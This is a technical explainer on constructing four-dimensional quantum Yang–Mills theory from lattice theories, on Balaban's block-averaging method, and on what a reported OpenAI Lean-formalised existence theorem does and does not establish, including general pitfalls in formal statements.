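Averages are integrals over all the links with weight $e^{-S_W}$, using the Haar measure, which treats all elements of the group alike. Because the group has finite volume, we don't need to pick a gauge. Osterwalder and Seiler proved in 1978 that Wilson's theory is reflection positive at every spacing. *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory* calls this a major advantage, since few methods can recover the property when a cutoff destroys it. A quantity that is at least zero at every spacing is also at least zero in any limit. So reflection positivity, the axiom that encodes quantum mechanics, and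 symmetry both take almost no extra work to prove in a lattice construction.

The other axioms take work to prove. A grid is unchanged only by quarter turns and shifts of whole grid steps, so one must prove that full rotational invariance holds in the limit $a\to0$. Regularity requires bounds that do not get worse as the grid gets finer. Clustering concerns behavior at infinite distance, so proving it requires an infinite box or control over a sequence of growing boxes.

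Asymptotic freedom sets the direction of the limit. With the formula for $g(a)$ given earlier,

$$\beta\approx\frac{11N^2}{12\pi^2}\,\log\frac{1}{a\Lambda},$$

so for SU(3) each halving of the spacing raises $\beta$ by about 0.58, and the continuum lies at $\beta=\infty$. Rigorous results about the lattice mass gap sit near the opposite end. A Lean project named *lgt* (2026) proves that the lattice theory with group U($n$) has a mass gap, but only when $\beta$ is very small. There the correlations die out over about one grid spacing, a length that vanishes in the continuum limit.

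### What would make the limit Yang–Mills theory

The committee, Douglas and colleagues, found OpenAI's first formal theorem a little too weak on this point. Several kinds of condition could address this weakness, but none resolves every issue by itself.

One could require the theory to be a limit of Wilson's lattice theories. This is the most direct link to what physicists simulate, but the bare statement admits impostors. Turn the formula for the coupling round:

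$$a\Lambda\approx\exp\Big(-\frac{24\pi^2}{11\,N\,g^2}\Big).$$

If $g$ stays fixed while $a$ shrinks, $\Lambda$ grows like $1/a$. Correlations extend only to distances of order $1/\Lambda$, so in the limit any two separate points become independent and the theory is empty. If $g^2$ shrinks too fast, say like $1/\log^2(1/a)$, then $\Lambda$ tends to zero and the coupling vanishes at every fixed distance, which should leave the theory of free gluons. The interesting theory appears only when $g$ varies with $a$ so that $\Lambda$ converges to a positive value. Because the empty and free theories are also limits of lattice Yang–Mills theories, a formal statement has to specify how $g$ depends on $a$ or require some property that those two theories lack.

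Even with the right path, the limit might depend on the sequence of spacings, which is the compactness worry again, and on the details of the grid. Wilson's action is one of many that reduce to the same classical expression. Physicists expect all reasonable choices to lead to the same continuum theory, a property they call universality. In March 2026, Douglas and colleagues listed a proof of universality among the missing pieces. If universality fails, "the Yang–Mills theory" could refer to more than one theory. A proof of existence for one choice of action would still give a theory, though, and universality could be proved later.

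A second approach uses Wilson loops. Multiply the link variables around any closed path $C$, take the trace, and average:

$$W(C)=\Big\langle \frac1N\operatorname{tr}\prod_{\ell\in C}U_\ell\Big\rangle .$$

Wilson loops are gauge invariant, depend on the order of multiplication, and together carry all the gauge-invariant information in a smooth field. They would be the natural variables if the average of every thin loop did not tend to zero. For a thin loop of length $L$, fluctuations at the scale of the grid suppress $W(C)$ by a factor of roughly $e^{-\text{const}\cdot g^2L/a}$, and $g^2/a$ goes to infinity even though $g^2$ goes to zero. A theorem that "all Wilson loops converge" could therefore be true but worthless, because the limits could all be zero. To avoid this, one has to divide out the factor or spread the loop over a region of fixed thickness. Seiler also reports that the 1982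 monograph proposed axioms for loops, worked out in discussions with Jürg Fröhlich and Osterwalder, but that nobody proved that a quantum theory in real time can be recovered from them.

Jaffe and Witten chose short-distance behaviour as their criterion, and mention the lattice only as a possible method. Their condition distinguishes the interacting theory from free gluons by the logarithms in the correlation functions. Checking it for a single two-point function is not enough, because any reflection-positive two-point function, logarithms included, is also the two-point function of a Gaussian theory with no interactions. Such a theory gets the higher correlations wrong and in general has no stress tensor, which is a good reason for Jaffe and Witten to demand one. Short-distance behaviour also cannot determine the whole theory. Perturbation theory expands in powers of $g^2$ and misses a correction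 proportional to $(r\Lambda)^4$, because in terms of the coupling at distance $r$ this is $e^{-96\pi^2/(11Ng^2)}$, which is smaller than any power of $g^2$ as $g\to0$. Two theories could agree to every order of perturbation theory and still differ by such terms, which may dominate at large distances.

The size of the box affects all of these conditions. On a torus of side $L$ the theory keeps its translation symmetry, but the only rotations it keeps are those built from quarter turns, so it cannot satisfy Euclidean invariance in full. A gap on the torus is also almost no evidence of a gap on $\mathbb{R}^4$. Even a free massless field has one on the torus, apart from a constant mode, because its waves must fit into the box and so have energy at least $2\pi/L$. This bound tends to zero as the box grows, and on $\mathbb{R}^4$ the field has no gap. The torus is also easier to handle when $L$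 is much smaller than $1/\Lambda$, because asymptotic freedom then makes the coupling weak at every distance that fits inside. On $\mathbb{R}^4$ there is no largest distance, so a proof has to deal with strong coupling as well.

Specialists disagree about where the main difficulty lies. In the discussion under Woit's post, Yoh Tanimoto, who was then working through the existing papers on the lattice limit, says that taking the continuum limit is already extremely hard. Woit answers that an asymptotically free theory has no real problem at short distances and that the difficulty is the growth of the coupling at long distances. Tanimoto has the stronger case on existence. Physicists may understand the short-distance behaviour well, but in 2000 nobody had used that understanding to complete a construction, and Jaffe and Witten wrote that even a construction on a torus would be a major breakthrough.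 The growth of the coupling is the obstacle to proving the mass gap, and it also makes existence harder to prove when the theorem is about $\mathbb{R}^4$.

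## What the Lean theorem says and whether it is about Yang–Mills theory

The committee accepts that the theory in OpenAI's submission is pure Yang–Mills theory in four dimensions. OpenAI offered a single Lean statement, the headline theorem, as the formal version of its claim. In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues call that theorem "initially a bit too weak" to establish that the theory is the right one, so they formulated stronger tests of their own, which the submission passed. They think the hard question is whether the theorem matches what OpenAI announced.

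### What is on record about the theorem

In a news report of 12 November on the committee's assessment, Antipov describes the construction as a continuum limit of a lattice theory. Earlier attempts ran into serious trouble taking that limit, and the committee judges that the new construction succeeds.

That describes how the model built the theory, which need not match the headline theorem's statement. A proof that "there is a quantum field theory with property P" may use the lattice throughout, but if the lattice is not part of P, someone citing the theorem cannot conclude that the theory came from a lattice.

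In their statements of 3 and 25 November, Douglas and colleagues do not quote the theorem or specify the gauge groups, the version of the Osterwalder–Schrader axioms, the observables or any hypotheses. Those details are in the Lean files that the committee put on GitHub. The table compares the official problem, as *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory* poses it, with what the committee and the press have reported.

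| Point | Official problem | OpenAI's pure Yang–Mills result | Source for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension | Four | Four | Antipov |
| Matter | None | None | Douglas and colleagues |
| Gauge groups | Every compact simple group | No list in the committee's two statements | Douglas and colleagues |
| Axioms | At least as strong as Wightman's or Osterwalder and Schrader's | No version named in the two statements | Douglas and colleagues |
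| Continuum limit | Required | Yes, starting from a lattice | Antipov |
| Infinite volume | Required | Uniqueness of the limit still open | Antipov |
| Identity as Yang–Mills theory | Local operators and short-distance behaviour | Headline theorem too weak at first, stronger tests passed | Douglas and colleagues |
| Mass gap | Required for the prize | Open | Antipov |
| Quarks | Not part of the problem | Separate claim, unassessed on 25 November | Douglas and colleagues |

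The last row is easy to overlook because the physics section of OpenAI's announcement is headed "Existence of quantum chromodynamics and completions of the Standard Model". The pure Yang–Mills theorem is the wrong result to cite as proof that quantum chromodynamics exists.

### One limit or several

The mass gap attracts most of the attention, but the missing uniqueness has more to do with what the theorem means. Write $\langle O\rangle_L$ for the average of some local quantity $O$ in a box of side $L$. Suppose one could show that doubling the box hardly changes this average:

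$$\big|\langle O\rangle_{2L}-\langle O\rangle_L\big|\le C\,e^{-mL}.$$

The changes from $L$ to $2L$, from $2L$ to $4L$ and so on would then have a finite sum, so the averages would converge. A mass gap of at least $m$, with the same $m$ for every box, would naturally give such a bound, because correlations would decay exponentially and the size of a large box would barely affect a measurement inside it.

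Without a bound of this type, a proof may have to rely on compactness, and then different sequences of growing boxes might have different limits. So it is not surprising that the gap and the uniqueness of the limit are both open.

Iron shows how several limits can arise. Below a certain temperature, a large piece of iron can be magnetised up or down, and conditions at its surface decide which, however large the piece is. Suppose that, in the same way, two sequences of boxes led to different field theories with measures $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. Their half-and-half mixture is also a limit of finite systems (toss a coin, then pick a box from one sequence or the other). It inherits reflection positivity, because the average of two numbers that are at least zero is at least zero, and it inherits any symmetry that both theories have. Clustering is where it fails. Let $A$ and $B$ be two quantities with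 averages $a_1,b_1$ in one theory and $a_2,b_2$ in the other. When $A$ and $B$ are very far apart,

$$\langle AB\rangle-\langle A\rangle\langle B\rangle \;\to\; \frac{a_1b_1+a_2b_2}{2}-\frac{(a_1+a_2)(b_1+b_2)}{4}=\frac{(a_1-a_2)(b_1-b_2)}{4}.$$

This is not zero if both averages differ between the theories, so the mixture has two vacua. An existence theorem that left out clustering would not rule out such a mixture, though physicists expect pure Yang–Mills theory without a topological term to have a single vacuum.

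Rotations raise a similar problem. If every large box gave the same limit whatever its tilt, that limit would have full rotational symmetry. Without this uniqueness, the symmetry must be proved another way. Averaging the limit over all tilts restores the symmetry but may spoil reflection positivity, since a tilted box is reflection positive only for reflections along its own axes.

The official problem requires a theory with certain properties. It does not require a proof that every sequence of boxes leads to that theory, so the missing uniqueness does not disqualify OpenAI's result. Because uniqueness is missing, the first thing to check in the Lean files is that the theorem's conclusion includes both rotational symmetry and clustering, with proofs that do not depend on the limit being unique.

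### How a correct theorem can be too weak

A small example in Lean has the same shape as the committee's finding. Suppose someone announces a proof that there is a prime number greater than 5, and submits this:

```lean
def candidate : Nat := 7

theorem headline : ∃ n : Nat, 5 < n :=
  ⟨candidate, by decide⟩

theorem stronger : Nat.Prime candidate := by
  norm_num [candidate]
```

The theorem `headline` is correct, but it states only that some number is greater than 5, which would also be true if the candidate were 8. Once Lean has accepted a "there exists" statement, later proofs can use the fact that a suitable number exists but can't recover which number the proof used. To establish more, a reviewer has to go back to the definition of `candidate`, which is the right object, and prove more about it, as `stronger` does.

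The committee's account fits this pattern. The committee found a loophole in the theorem, and the submission then passed the stronger tests. In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues do not describe the loophole, list the tests, or say whether the tests are further Lean theorems, which the kernel would have checked, or conditions that the members confirmed by reading. An outsider could rerun Lean theorems and would only need to judge whether they are the right tests, but would also have to trust the members' reading if they checked the tests that way.

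How much can a "bit too weak" let through? The following example is not a guess at the loophole that the committee found, but it shows that the amount can be large. Start with Wilson's lattice theory and keep $\beta$ fixed at a small value while the spacing $a$ goes to zero. This is the wrong way to take the limit, since $\beta$ ought to grow. For each plaquette $p$, located at $x_p$, let $X_p$ be its disagreement $1-\frac1N\operatorname{Re}\operatorname{tr}U_p$ minus the average value of that quantity. At small $\beta$, correlations between plaquettes die off exponentially within about one grid spacing (the Lean project *lgt* proves this for the groups U($n$), and it also holds for SU($N$)). Now smear the plaquettes with a test function $f$:

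$$\varphi_a(f)=a^2\sum_p f(x_p)\,X_p .$$

A region of fixed size contains a number of plaquettes proportional to $1/a^4$, and they are nearly independent. The sum therefore fluctuates by an amount proportional to $1/a^2$, and the factor $a^2$ in front keeps the fluctuations finite. By the central limit theorem, $\varphi_a(f)$ becomes Gaussian as $a\to0$, with generating functional

$$S(f)=\exp\Big(-\tfrac12\,\sigma^2\!\int f(x)^2\,d^4x\Big)$$

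for some $\sigma>0$. This is white noise, a field whose values at different points have nothing to do with one another.

White noise does remarkably well on the axioms. The integral of $f^2$ stays the same under every rotation and shift, so full Euclidean invariance appears even though the grid had only quarter turns. $S$ is analytic, and distant regions are independent. For reflection positivity, take an expression $A$ in the field at positive times. Its reflection $\theta A$ involves only negative times, so the two are independent, and

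$$\int\overline{\theta A}\,A\,d\mu=\Big|\int A\,d\mu\Big|^2\ge0 .$$

The same equation shows that the theory is physically trivial. The squared length of every state depends only on its average, so every state is a multiple of the vacuum plus a vector of length zero. The space of states is therefore one-dimensional, with no particles and no dynamics. The theory is nevertheless a limit of the genuine four-dimensional lattice theory without matter, and its field is not zero.

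The Glimm–Jaffe axioms exclude white noise by requiring the two-point function to be locally integrable when the regularity bound uses $p=2$, as it must here. The two-point function of white noise is zero at distinct points and infinitely concentrated where the points meet, so it is not an integrable function. If a Lean translation of the axioms omitted this requirement, someone could prove the resulting theorem with white noise. The original Osterwalder–Schrader axioms cover only correlations at distinct points, where those of white noise all vanish. White noise therefore satisfies these axioms, and only a separate non-triviality requirement excludes it.

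A useful test therefore has to hold for the construction and fail for theories that are not Yang–Mills theory. The committee has reported that its tests hold for OpenAI's construction. Anyone who has the tests can check how strong they are by trying them on white noise and on the theory of free gluons, since a test that free gluons pass is little evidence that the construction is Yang–Mills theory.

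Even strong tests leave some judgement to physicists. Nobody had constructed an exact four-dimensional Yang–Mills theory before, so there was nothing to compare the new one with. To say that the construction is Yang–Mills theory is to say that it has the properties by which physicists would recognise the theory. The official problem lists such properties, but two people wrote the list, and a specialist could reasonably want more.

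### The definitions that decide what it means

The name of a Lean theorem is a poor guide to its content, even when its author has been careful. The main theorems of *lgt* are called `ym_mass_gap_exponential_decay` and `ym_mass_gap_rate_exists`. They have complete proofs, and the project adds no axioms. They apply when the group is U($n$) with $n\ge1$, the grid has at least two dimensions and at least three points along each side, and $\beta$ is below a small bound. The case $n=1$ is the group of electromagnetism. Continuum electromagnetism without matter has no mass gap, because it consists of massless photons, but the theorems give a mass gap for its lattice version. The mass gap in these theorems therefore cannot be the one in the prize problem.

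For OpenAI's theorem, readers have to check the definitions of the gauge group, the theory, its averages and the limit in the same way. In each definition, a choice that looks ordinary can be wrong. The examples below are general pitfalls in Lean, and nothing in the committee's statements suggests that OpenAI's code contains them.

Mathlib's condition `IsSimpleGroup` could be used by mistake to formalize "simple" in the phrase "compact simple group". It has the algebraists' meaning, which is that the group has no normal subgroups except the trivial one and itself. (A subgroup is normal if conjugation $h\mapsto ghg^{-1}$ by every element $g$ of the group maps it to itself.) SU(3) is not simple in this sense. It contains the matrix $e^{2\pi i/3}$ times the identity, which has determinant $(e^{2\pi i/3})^3=1$ and commutes with everything, so that matrix, its square and the identity form a normal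 subgroup with three elements. In physics and in the official problem, "simple" has the meaning used for continuous groups, which allows small discrete normal subgroups like this one. A theorem about every compact group that satisfies `IsSimpleGroup` would therefore leave out SU(3), the group of the strong force. It would also include the group with two elements, which is discrete and so gives a theory without gluons.

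The definition of a theory can fail more badly. In the following code, `structure` introduces a new kind of object by listing what it must contain, and `Nonempty` means that at least one such object exists:

```lean
structure GaugeTheory (G : Type) where
  correlation : Nat → Int
  nonneg : ∀ t, 0 ≤ correlation t

theorem exists_for_every_group (G : Type) :
    Nonempty (GaugeTheory G) :=
  ⟨⟨fun _ => 0, fun _ => Int.le_refl 0⟩⟩
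```

Neither of the theorem's two conditions uses the group `G`, which occurs only in the name of the structure, although the theorem appears to give a gauge theory for every `G`. The same zero correlation satisfies both conditions for SU(3) and for a `G` with no multiplication. A real formalization would be much longer, and the connection to the group could be lost partway through. Because the Osterwalder–Schrader axioms do not involve a gauge group, a reader should find out which other clauses make the connection.

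Every function in Lean must return a value, so Mathlib assigns a default value where ordinary mathematics has none. One divided by zero is 0, and so is the integral of a function that has no integral. This is convenient, and it is harmless as long as people prove that their integrals exist, which is easy on a finite lattice. In the continuum, someone could write the physicists' formula for an average, $\frac1Z\int O\,e^{-S}$, with a measure for which the integrals diverge. Both integrals would then be 0 in Lean, and so would the average. An average that is always 0 satisfies the inequality in reflection positivity, so the theorem, or the definitions it uses, must state that the relevant integrals converge.

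The statement "for every spacing $a$ there is a bound $C$" is weaker than "there is a bound $C$ that works for every spacing $a$", though in Lean the two differ only in the order of two quantifiers. For example, one gets $\operatorname{tr}F^2$ from the lattice roughly by dividing a plaquette's disagreement by $a^4$. The disagreement is at most 2, so the result is at most $2/a^4$, which immediately proves the weaker statement. But this bound grows by a factor of 10,000 each time the grid becomes ten times finer, so it is useless in the limit. The difficulty of the subject lies in finding a single $C$ for all spacings.

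A Lean theorem can also include an unproved hypothesis, as in "if the lattice averages satisfy a certain uniform bound, then the theory exists". Lean would accept a proof of that, and the hypothesis would not appear in the list of axioms, because it is part of the theorem's statement. Assumptions are acceptable if they are declared. The first release of the formal free field, for example, assumed three textbook results: Minlos' theorem, the nuclear property of Schwartz space and Goursat's theorem. But for an existence claim of this size, proving the hypothesis could be the entire problem. According to Antipov, the experts in the OpenAI review checked the formulations, the dependencies and whether the code runs.

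### How the committee compared the definitions

In their statement of 3 November, Douglas and colleagues say they were checking whether the formalization agrees with the informal treatment, the version in ordinary mathematical prose, as well as with standard definitions. Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, reports that the unreleased manuscript is 1,147 pages long.

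Agreement between the Lean code and the standard definitions is better evidence that the theorem is about Yang–Mills theory than agreement between the code and the prose. The textbooks and the official problem are older than the model's proof, so they provide an independent standard. The prose and the code both came from OpenAI and could easily share a misunderstanding. Comparing them is still worthwhile, because it can reveal that the prose states a stronger theorem than the code does. A reader who trusted the prose and had heard that "the proof is in Lean" would then wrongly believe that the computer had checked the stronger theorem.

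The reviewers used OpenAI's model Astra to study the code, and they admit that they don't fully understand the proof, as Antipov relates from Scientific American's coverage. They may still be able to judge what the theorem means, because a reviewer can understand the definitions without knowing why the estimates behind the theorem work. Many people understand Fermat's Last Theorem, which is about whole numbers and their powers, but very few of them could follow its proof.

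The comparison is limited because Fermat's statement contains nothing that its proof had to construct, whereas the committee's stronger tests concern the particular theory that the submission constructs. The reviewers therefore had to understand how the code defines that theory, even if they skipped the proofs of its properties. If Astra misread a definition, the kernel would not detect the mistake. People can check for this by tracing each important definition back to Mathlib, which is tedious but much quicker than reading the proof.

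Outsiders have reason to want such checks for AI-written code in general. Two days after the Yang–Mills code appeared, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean published Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The post accepts that Lean code is an important signal, but says readers should run certain tests on AI-generated code before relying on it. It also warns that nobody had yet run these tests systematically on OpenAI's large October release of mathematics papers, about 45% of which came with Lean code. The Yang–Mills proof was in a better position because five physicists had examined its definitions and found something to correct.

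Most of the reported criticism of OpenAI's physics results has been about other matters. Antipov reports that some mathematicians objected to the closed review, and the critic whom theHigherGeometer quoted was attacking the Standard Model material. To object effectively to the pure theorem, a critic would have to identify a faulty definition in the Lean files or a theory that passes the committee's tests but isn't Yang–Mills theory.

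## The construction behind the proof and the earlier work it rests on

OpenAI's proof obtains the continuum theory as a limit of lattice theories, and the committee has linked the way the proof takes that limit to the mathematical physicist Tadeusz Balaban. In its first statement, which Woit quotes in *First Concrete Evidence for String Theory* (2026), and earlier posts on the same blog page, the committee counts Balaban's ideas among the important elements that enabled OpenAI to follow the theory "all the way to infinite distances".

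Balaban published his method in the 1980s. It starts from a very fine grid, averages over small blocks to get a theory on a coarser grid, and repeats this until the spacing reaches a fixed size. The question is then whether the coarse theory approaches a limit as the starting grid gets finer. The steps below follow this method in outline, but OpenAI's proof may carry out any of them differently.

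### Two dimensions, where averaging is exact

In a spacetime with only two dimensions, the whole procedure fits in a paragraph. Replace Wilson's weight for each plaquette by $p_t(U_p)$, where $p_t$ is the probability density of a random walk on the group that starts at the identity and runs for a time $t$. In suitable units $t=g^2a^2$, and for small $a$ this weight does the same job as Wilson's. On a plane the plaquettes are statistically independent. The product of links around a square of side $2a$ combines the four plaquettes inside it, so it amounts to four independent walks, one after the other:

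$$p_t * p_t * p_t * p_t = p_{4t},\qquad 4t=g^2(2a)^2 .$$

The star stands for chaining the walks together. The coarse theory has exactly the same form as the fine one, with the same $g$, so refining the grid changes nothing for loops that already fit on it. The continuum limit follows immediately. Alexander Migdal noticed this property in the 1970s, and mathematicians later built the complete two-dimensional theory on it.

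Four dimensions differ from two because the plaquettes outnumber the free variables. A grid in the plane has two links and one plaquette per point. The freedom to change convention at each point uses up one link, which leaves one free variable for the one plaquette. In four dimensions, each point has four links and six plaquettes, but only three free variables. The plaquettes cannot all vary independently, and on every small cube, five faces determine the sixth. A disturbance in one place therefore affects its neighbours, and averaging produces a more complicated action than the one it started from.

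### One averaging step in four dimensions

The construction divides the grid into blocks of $2\times2\times2\times2$ points, each with a representative point $y$. These representatives form the coarse grid, and each coarse link joins $y$ to the representative $y'$ of a neighbouring block. The group element on each coarse link should summarise all the fine links in between.

For every point $x$ in the block, there is a path $\gamma_x$ that goes from $y$ to $x$, takes two steps across to the matching point of the next block, and returns to $y'$. That makes 16 paths, each with its own product of links $U(\gamma_x)$. One can't simply average the 16 matrices, because the result may leave the group. (The average of a rotation by 0 degrees and a rotation by 180 degrees in the plane is the zero matrix.) Balaban's solution was to compare each path with the straight one, $\gamma_y$, and average the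 logarithms:

$$V=\exp\Big(\frac1{16}\sum_x\log\big(U(\gamma_x)\,U(\gamma_y)^{-1}\big)\Big)\,U(\gamma_y).$$

Each product inside the logarithm is taken around a closed loop based at $y$, and it is close to the identity when the field is weak. Changing the convention by $h$ turns $V$ into $h(y)\,V\,h(y')^{-1}$, so $V$ transforms as a link variable does.

Now hold all the coarse links fixed and integrate over every fine field that has those averages:

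$$e^{-S_1(V)}=\int \delta(V,\bar U)\,e^{-S_0(U)}\,dU .$$

Here $\bar U$ is the averages of the fine field $U$, the delta function keeps only the fields with $\bar U=V$, and $S_1$ is the *effective action*. Everything so far is exact. Integrating $e^{-S_1}$ over the coarse links gives the original $Z$, and any quantity that depends only on the coarse links has the same average in both theories. Block averaging also does not affect reflection positivity, because it is only a way of computing averages in Wilson's theory, which is reflection positive at every spacing.

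To estimate the integral, Balaban first looks for the fine field that has the required averages and the smallest action. Call it $U_V$. Every other permitted field is $U_V$ plus a fluctuation, and for weak coupling the integral over fluctuations is nearly Gaussian. Some fluctuations only change the convention and cost no action at all, so one has to fix a gauge inside each block before the Gaussian approximation makes sense. Since the block averages can't move, a fluctuation can't vary slowly over many blocks, and its correlations die off exponentially within a few of them. The effective action therefore breaks up into local pieces:

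$$S_1(V)=\frac{1}{g_1^2}A(U_V)+\text{constant}+\sum_X E(X,V),\qquad |E(X,V)|\le C\,e^{-\kappa\, d(X)} .$$

$A$ is the lattice action without its factor $1/g^2$, $X$ runs over connected clusters of blocks, and $d(X)$ is the size of $X$. Distant blocks hardly influence each other directly.

This expression has infinitely many terms, but most of them shrink as the step is repeated. A term with two more derivatives than $|F|^2$, such as $a^2|DF|^2$ (where $D$ is the covariant derivative), shrinks by a factor of four relative to its natural size each time the spacing doubles. A mass term $|A_\mu|^2$ would grow by a factor of four, but gauge invariance forbids it. The constant term drops out of every average. The only number left to track is the coefficient of $|F|^2$, which neither grows nor shrinks by a fixed factor.

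The same counting explains how rotational symmetry can return. No gauge-invariant term of the same order as $|F|^2$ can single out the grid's directions while respecting its quarter turns and reflections. The simplest terms that single out those directions have two more derivatives, so averaging suppresses them.

### Following the coupling

To leading order, known as one loop, the coupling at spacing $a$ obeys

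$$\frac{1}{g^2(a)}=\frac{11N}{24\pi^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{a\Lambda}.$$

This is the formula for $g(a)$ given earlier, turned upside down. It comes from the Gaussian integral over fluctuations, whose value depends on the background field $U_V$ and so adds something to the coefficient of $|F|^2$. The factor 11 has a physical explanation, because

$$\frac{11N}{24\pi^2}=\frac{1}{8\pi^2}\Big(4N-\frac N3\Big).$$

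Gluons carry colour charge and have spin. The $4N$ comes from their spin, which lines up with a colour-magnetic field and strengthens it, as atoms do in a paramagnet. The $-N/3$ comes from their orbital motion, which opposes the field. A relativistic vacuum that strengthens magnetic fields also makes charges look weaker from close by. The spin term is twelve times as large as the orbital term, so the coupling falls at short distances.

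For SU(3) the coefficient is $33/(24\pi^2)\approx0.139$. Halving the spacing adds $0.139\times\ln 2\approx0.097$ to $1/g^2$, and so about 0.58 to $\beta=6/g^2$. Suppose we want $g^2=1$, or $\beta=6$, at some fixed reference length. The table gives the coupling that a finer grid must start with.

| Halvings of the spacing | Spacing relative to the reference length | $1/g^2$ | $g^2$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
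| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 10 | about 1/1,000 | 1.97 | 0.51 | 11.8 |
| 100 | about $10^{-30}$ | 10.7 | 0.094 | 63.9 |
| 1,000 | about $10^{-301}$ | 97.6 | 0.010 | 585 |

Block averaging follows the table from bottom to top. Each doubling of the spacing lowers $1/g^2$ by 0.097, and the coupling reaches 1 after the right number of steps.

A proof can't rely on the one-loop formula alone, because small errors in each step add up over an unlimited number of steps. With $k$ counting the halvings, a more accurate rule for SU(3) is

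$$\frac1{g_{k+1}^2}=\frac1{g_k^2}+0.0966+0.0057\,g_k^2+O(g_k^4).$$

Since $g_k^2$ falls roughly like $10/k$, the extra term adds up like $1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots$, which grows slowly but without limit. Over 1,000 halvings, the extra term totals about 0.27. Starting from the last row of the table and averaging 1,000 times would give $g^2\approx1.4$ instead of 1. The remaining errors are proportional to $g_k^4$, and so to $1/k^2$, and their sum is finite. The coupling at the reference length therefore converges once the calculation includes the second correction.

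The limit is tractable because the coupling in Yang–Mills theory shrinks at short distances, which makes the extra steps at the fine end the most accurate ones. If the coupling were the same at every scale, each step would contribute the same error, and a thousand steps would contribute a thousand times as much. If it grew at short distances, as in electromagnetism with electrons, the approximation would already fail on the finest grids.

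### Where the field is large

All of this assumed a weak field. Strong fields are unlikely, but the integral includes them, and the logarithms in the averaging formula may not exist for them.

Wilson's action gives an exact expression for how unlikely they are. Write $|M|^2$ for $\operatorname{tr}M^\dagger M$. Then $|U_p-1|^2=2N-2\operatorname{Re}\operatorname{tr}U_p$, and the weight of a single plaquette becomes

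$$e^{-\beta\left(1-\frac1N\operatorname{Re}\operatorname{tr}U_p\right)}=e^{-|U_p-1|^2/g^2}.$$

A typical plaquette therefore differs from the identity by about $g$. The field counts as large where the difference exceeds $g\ln(1/g^2)$. The weight there is at most $e^{-(\ln 1/g^2)^2}$, or about $6\times10^{-10}$ when $g^2=0.01$.

But the grid in the last row of the table has about $10^{1204}$ points for each block of the reference size. With so many points, large fields are certain to occur in enormous numbers. A proof has to allow for them anywhere and show that their combined effect stays small.

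The standard argument compares how strongly a large-field region is suppressed with the number of shapes it can take. On a four-dimensional grid, at most $22^n$ connected shapes of $n$ blocks contain a given block. If each block multiplies the region's weight by $6\times10^{-10}$, the shapes of size $n$ contribute at most $(22\times6\times10^{-10})^n$ in total, and the sum over $n$ is tiny. This rough version still works at $g^2=0.1$, where the factor per block is 0.005 and 22 times that is 0.11. At $g^2=0.2$ the product is about 1.6, so the sum diverges and the argument fails.

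The real estimates are much harder than this. A large-field region on a fine grid remains after an averaging step as a patch in which the effective action has no explicit formula, only an upper bound on its weight. The following steps must carry the patch along while the coupling grows.

### From bounds to a limit

Control over every step leads first to a result called *ultraviolet stability*. After one divides out explicit constants, the total weight $Z_a$ of the theory with spacing $a$ satisfies

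$$e^{-E_-|T|}\le Z_a\le e^{E_+|T|},$$

where $|T|$ is the volume of the box and $E_\pm$ do not depend on $a$. ("Ultraviolet" is physicists' word for short distances.) The total weight then neither vanishes nor blows up as the grid gets finer.

This falls well short of constructing the theory. An average is a ratio of two integrals, and both can stay within fixed bounds while their ratio keeps oscillating. To calculate the averages, one adds a small multiple $J\,O$ of the observable $O$ to the action, tracks this term through every averaging step, and differentiates with respect to $J$ at the end. Products of fields at a point, such as $\operatorname{tr}F^2$, also need the subtractions described earlier, which must be updated at each scale.

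Convergence can then be proved by comparing neighbouring grids. Averaging once from spacing $a/2$ gives a theory with spacing $a$ whose action differs from Wilson's mainly by terms that shrink fourfold per step, provided that the couplings match at the reference length. If that length is $k$ steps away, the difference there is roughly $4^{-k}$. The differences between successive grids therefore have a finite sum, like $1+\frac14+\frac1{16}+\dots$, and the averages converge to a single value. Without this comparison, uniform bounds still give a limit by compactness, but only along some subsequence of grids.

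### Why large distances are a separate difficulty

Block averaging can't continue forever. From $g^2=1$, each further doubling lowers $1/g^2$ by 0.097, so after about ten doublings the formula gives zero, which would mean an infinite coupling. By then the formula no longer describes the actual theory, in which nothing becomes infinite. The large-field estimate fails long before that point.

Going from $g^2=0.1$, where the rough counting argument above still worked, to $g^2=1$ takes about 93 doublings of the length scale, or a factor of about $10^{28}$. A box small enough for the coupling to stay weak throughout would be far smaller than a proton.

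This is why *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory* lists the passage from a torus to $\mathbb{R}^4$ as a separate obstacle. But each averaging step is local, so it works equally well in a box of any size. One can stop averaging at a length where the coupling is still weak, which leaves a coarse lattice theory in a box as large as one likes. The short-distance problem is then solved, and the remaining problem resembles one in the statistical mechanics of magnets.

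A general tool for such problems is the chessboard estimate, which follows from repeated use of reflection positivity. Suppose that the box contains $n$ blocks, and let $A_B$ be the copy, reflected as needed, of some quantity $A$ in block $B$. Then

$$|\langle A\rangle|\le\Big\langle\prod_B A_B\Big\rangle^{1/n}.$$

The right-hand average is a ratio of two total weights. If stability bounds the numerator from above by $e^{En}$ and the denominator from below by $e^{-E'n}$, the $n$th root of the ratio is at most $e^{E+E'}$, whatever the size of the box. Such bounds let one extract an infinite-volume limit by compactness, without knowing how fast correlations decay.

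That also answers Woit's question, soon after the announcement, about what an infinite-volume limit could mean when nobody knows whether the theory has a mass gap. The limit can exist without a gap, because its existence requires bounds, while a gap requires exponential decay of correlations. For example, the free massless field is defined on all of $\mathbb{R}^4$ and has no gap.

A natural way to prove the mass gap as well would be to average until the coupling becomes strong and then apply a theorem about strong coupling. The lattice result in *lgt*, for example, uses Roland Dobrushin's criterion, under which correlations decay exponentially if the total influence of all other links on any one link is less than 1. But this criterion requires a very small $\beta$, whereas the averaging estimates require a large one. Connecting the two ranges would complete most of a proof of the mass gap.

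### What Balaban proved, and what came after

Before Balaban's work on the non-abelian case, most rigorous results concerned easier theories. For the abelian group U(1), Leonard Gross (not the committee's chairman) took the continuum limit of the lattice theory in three dimensions in 1983, and Bruce Driver did the same in four dimensions in 1987. Both limits are electromagnetism without charges, a free theory.

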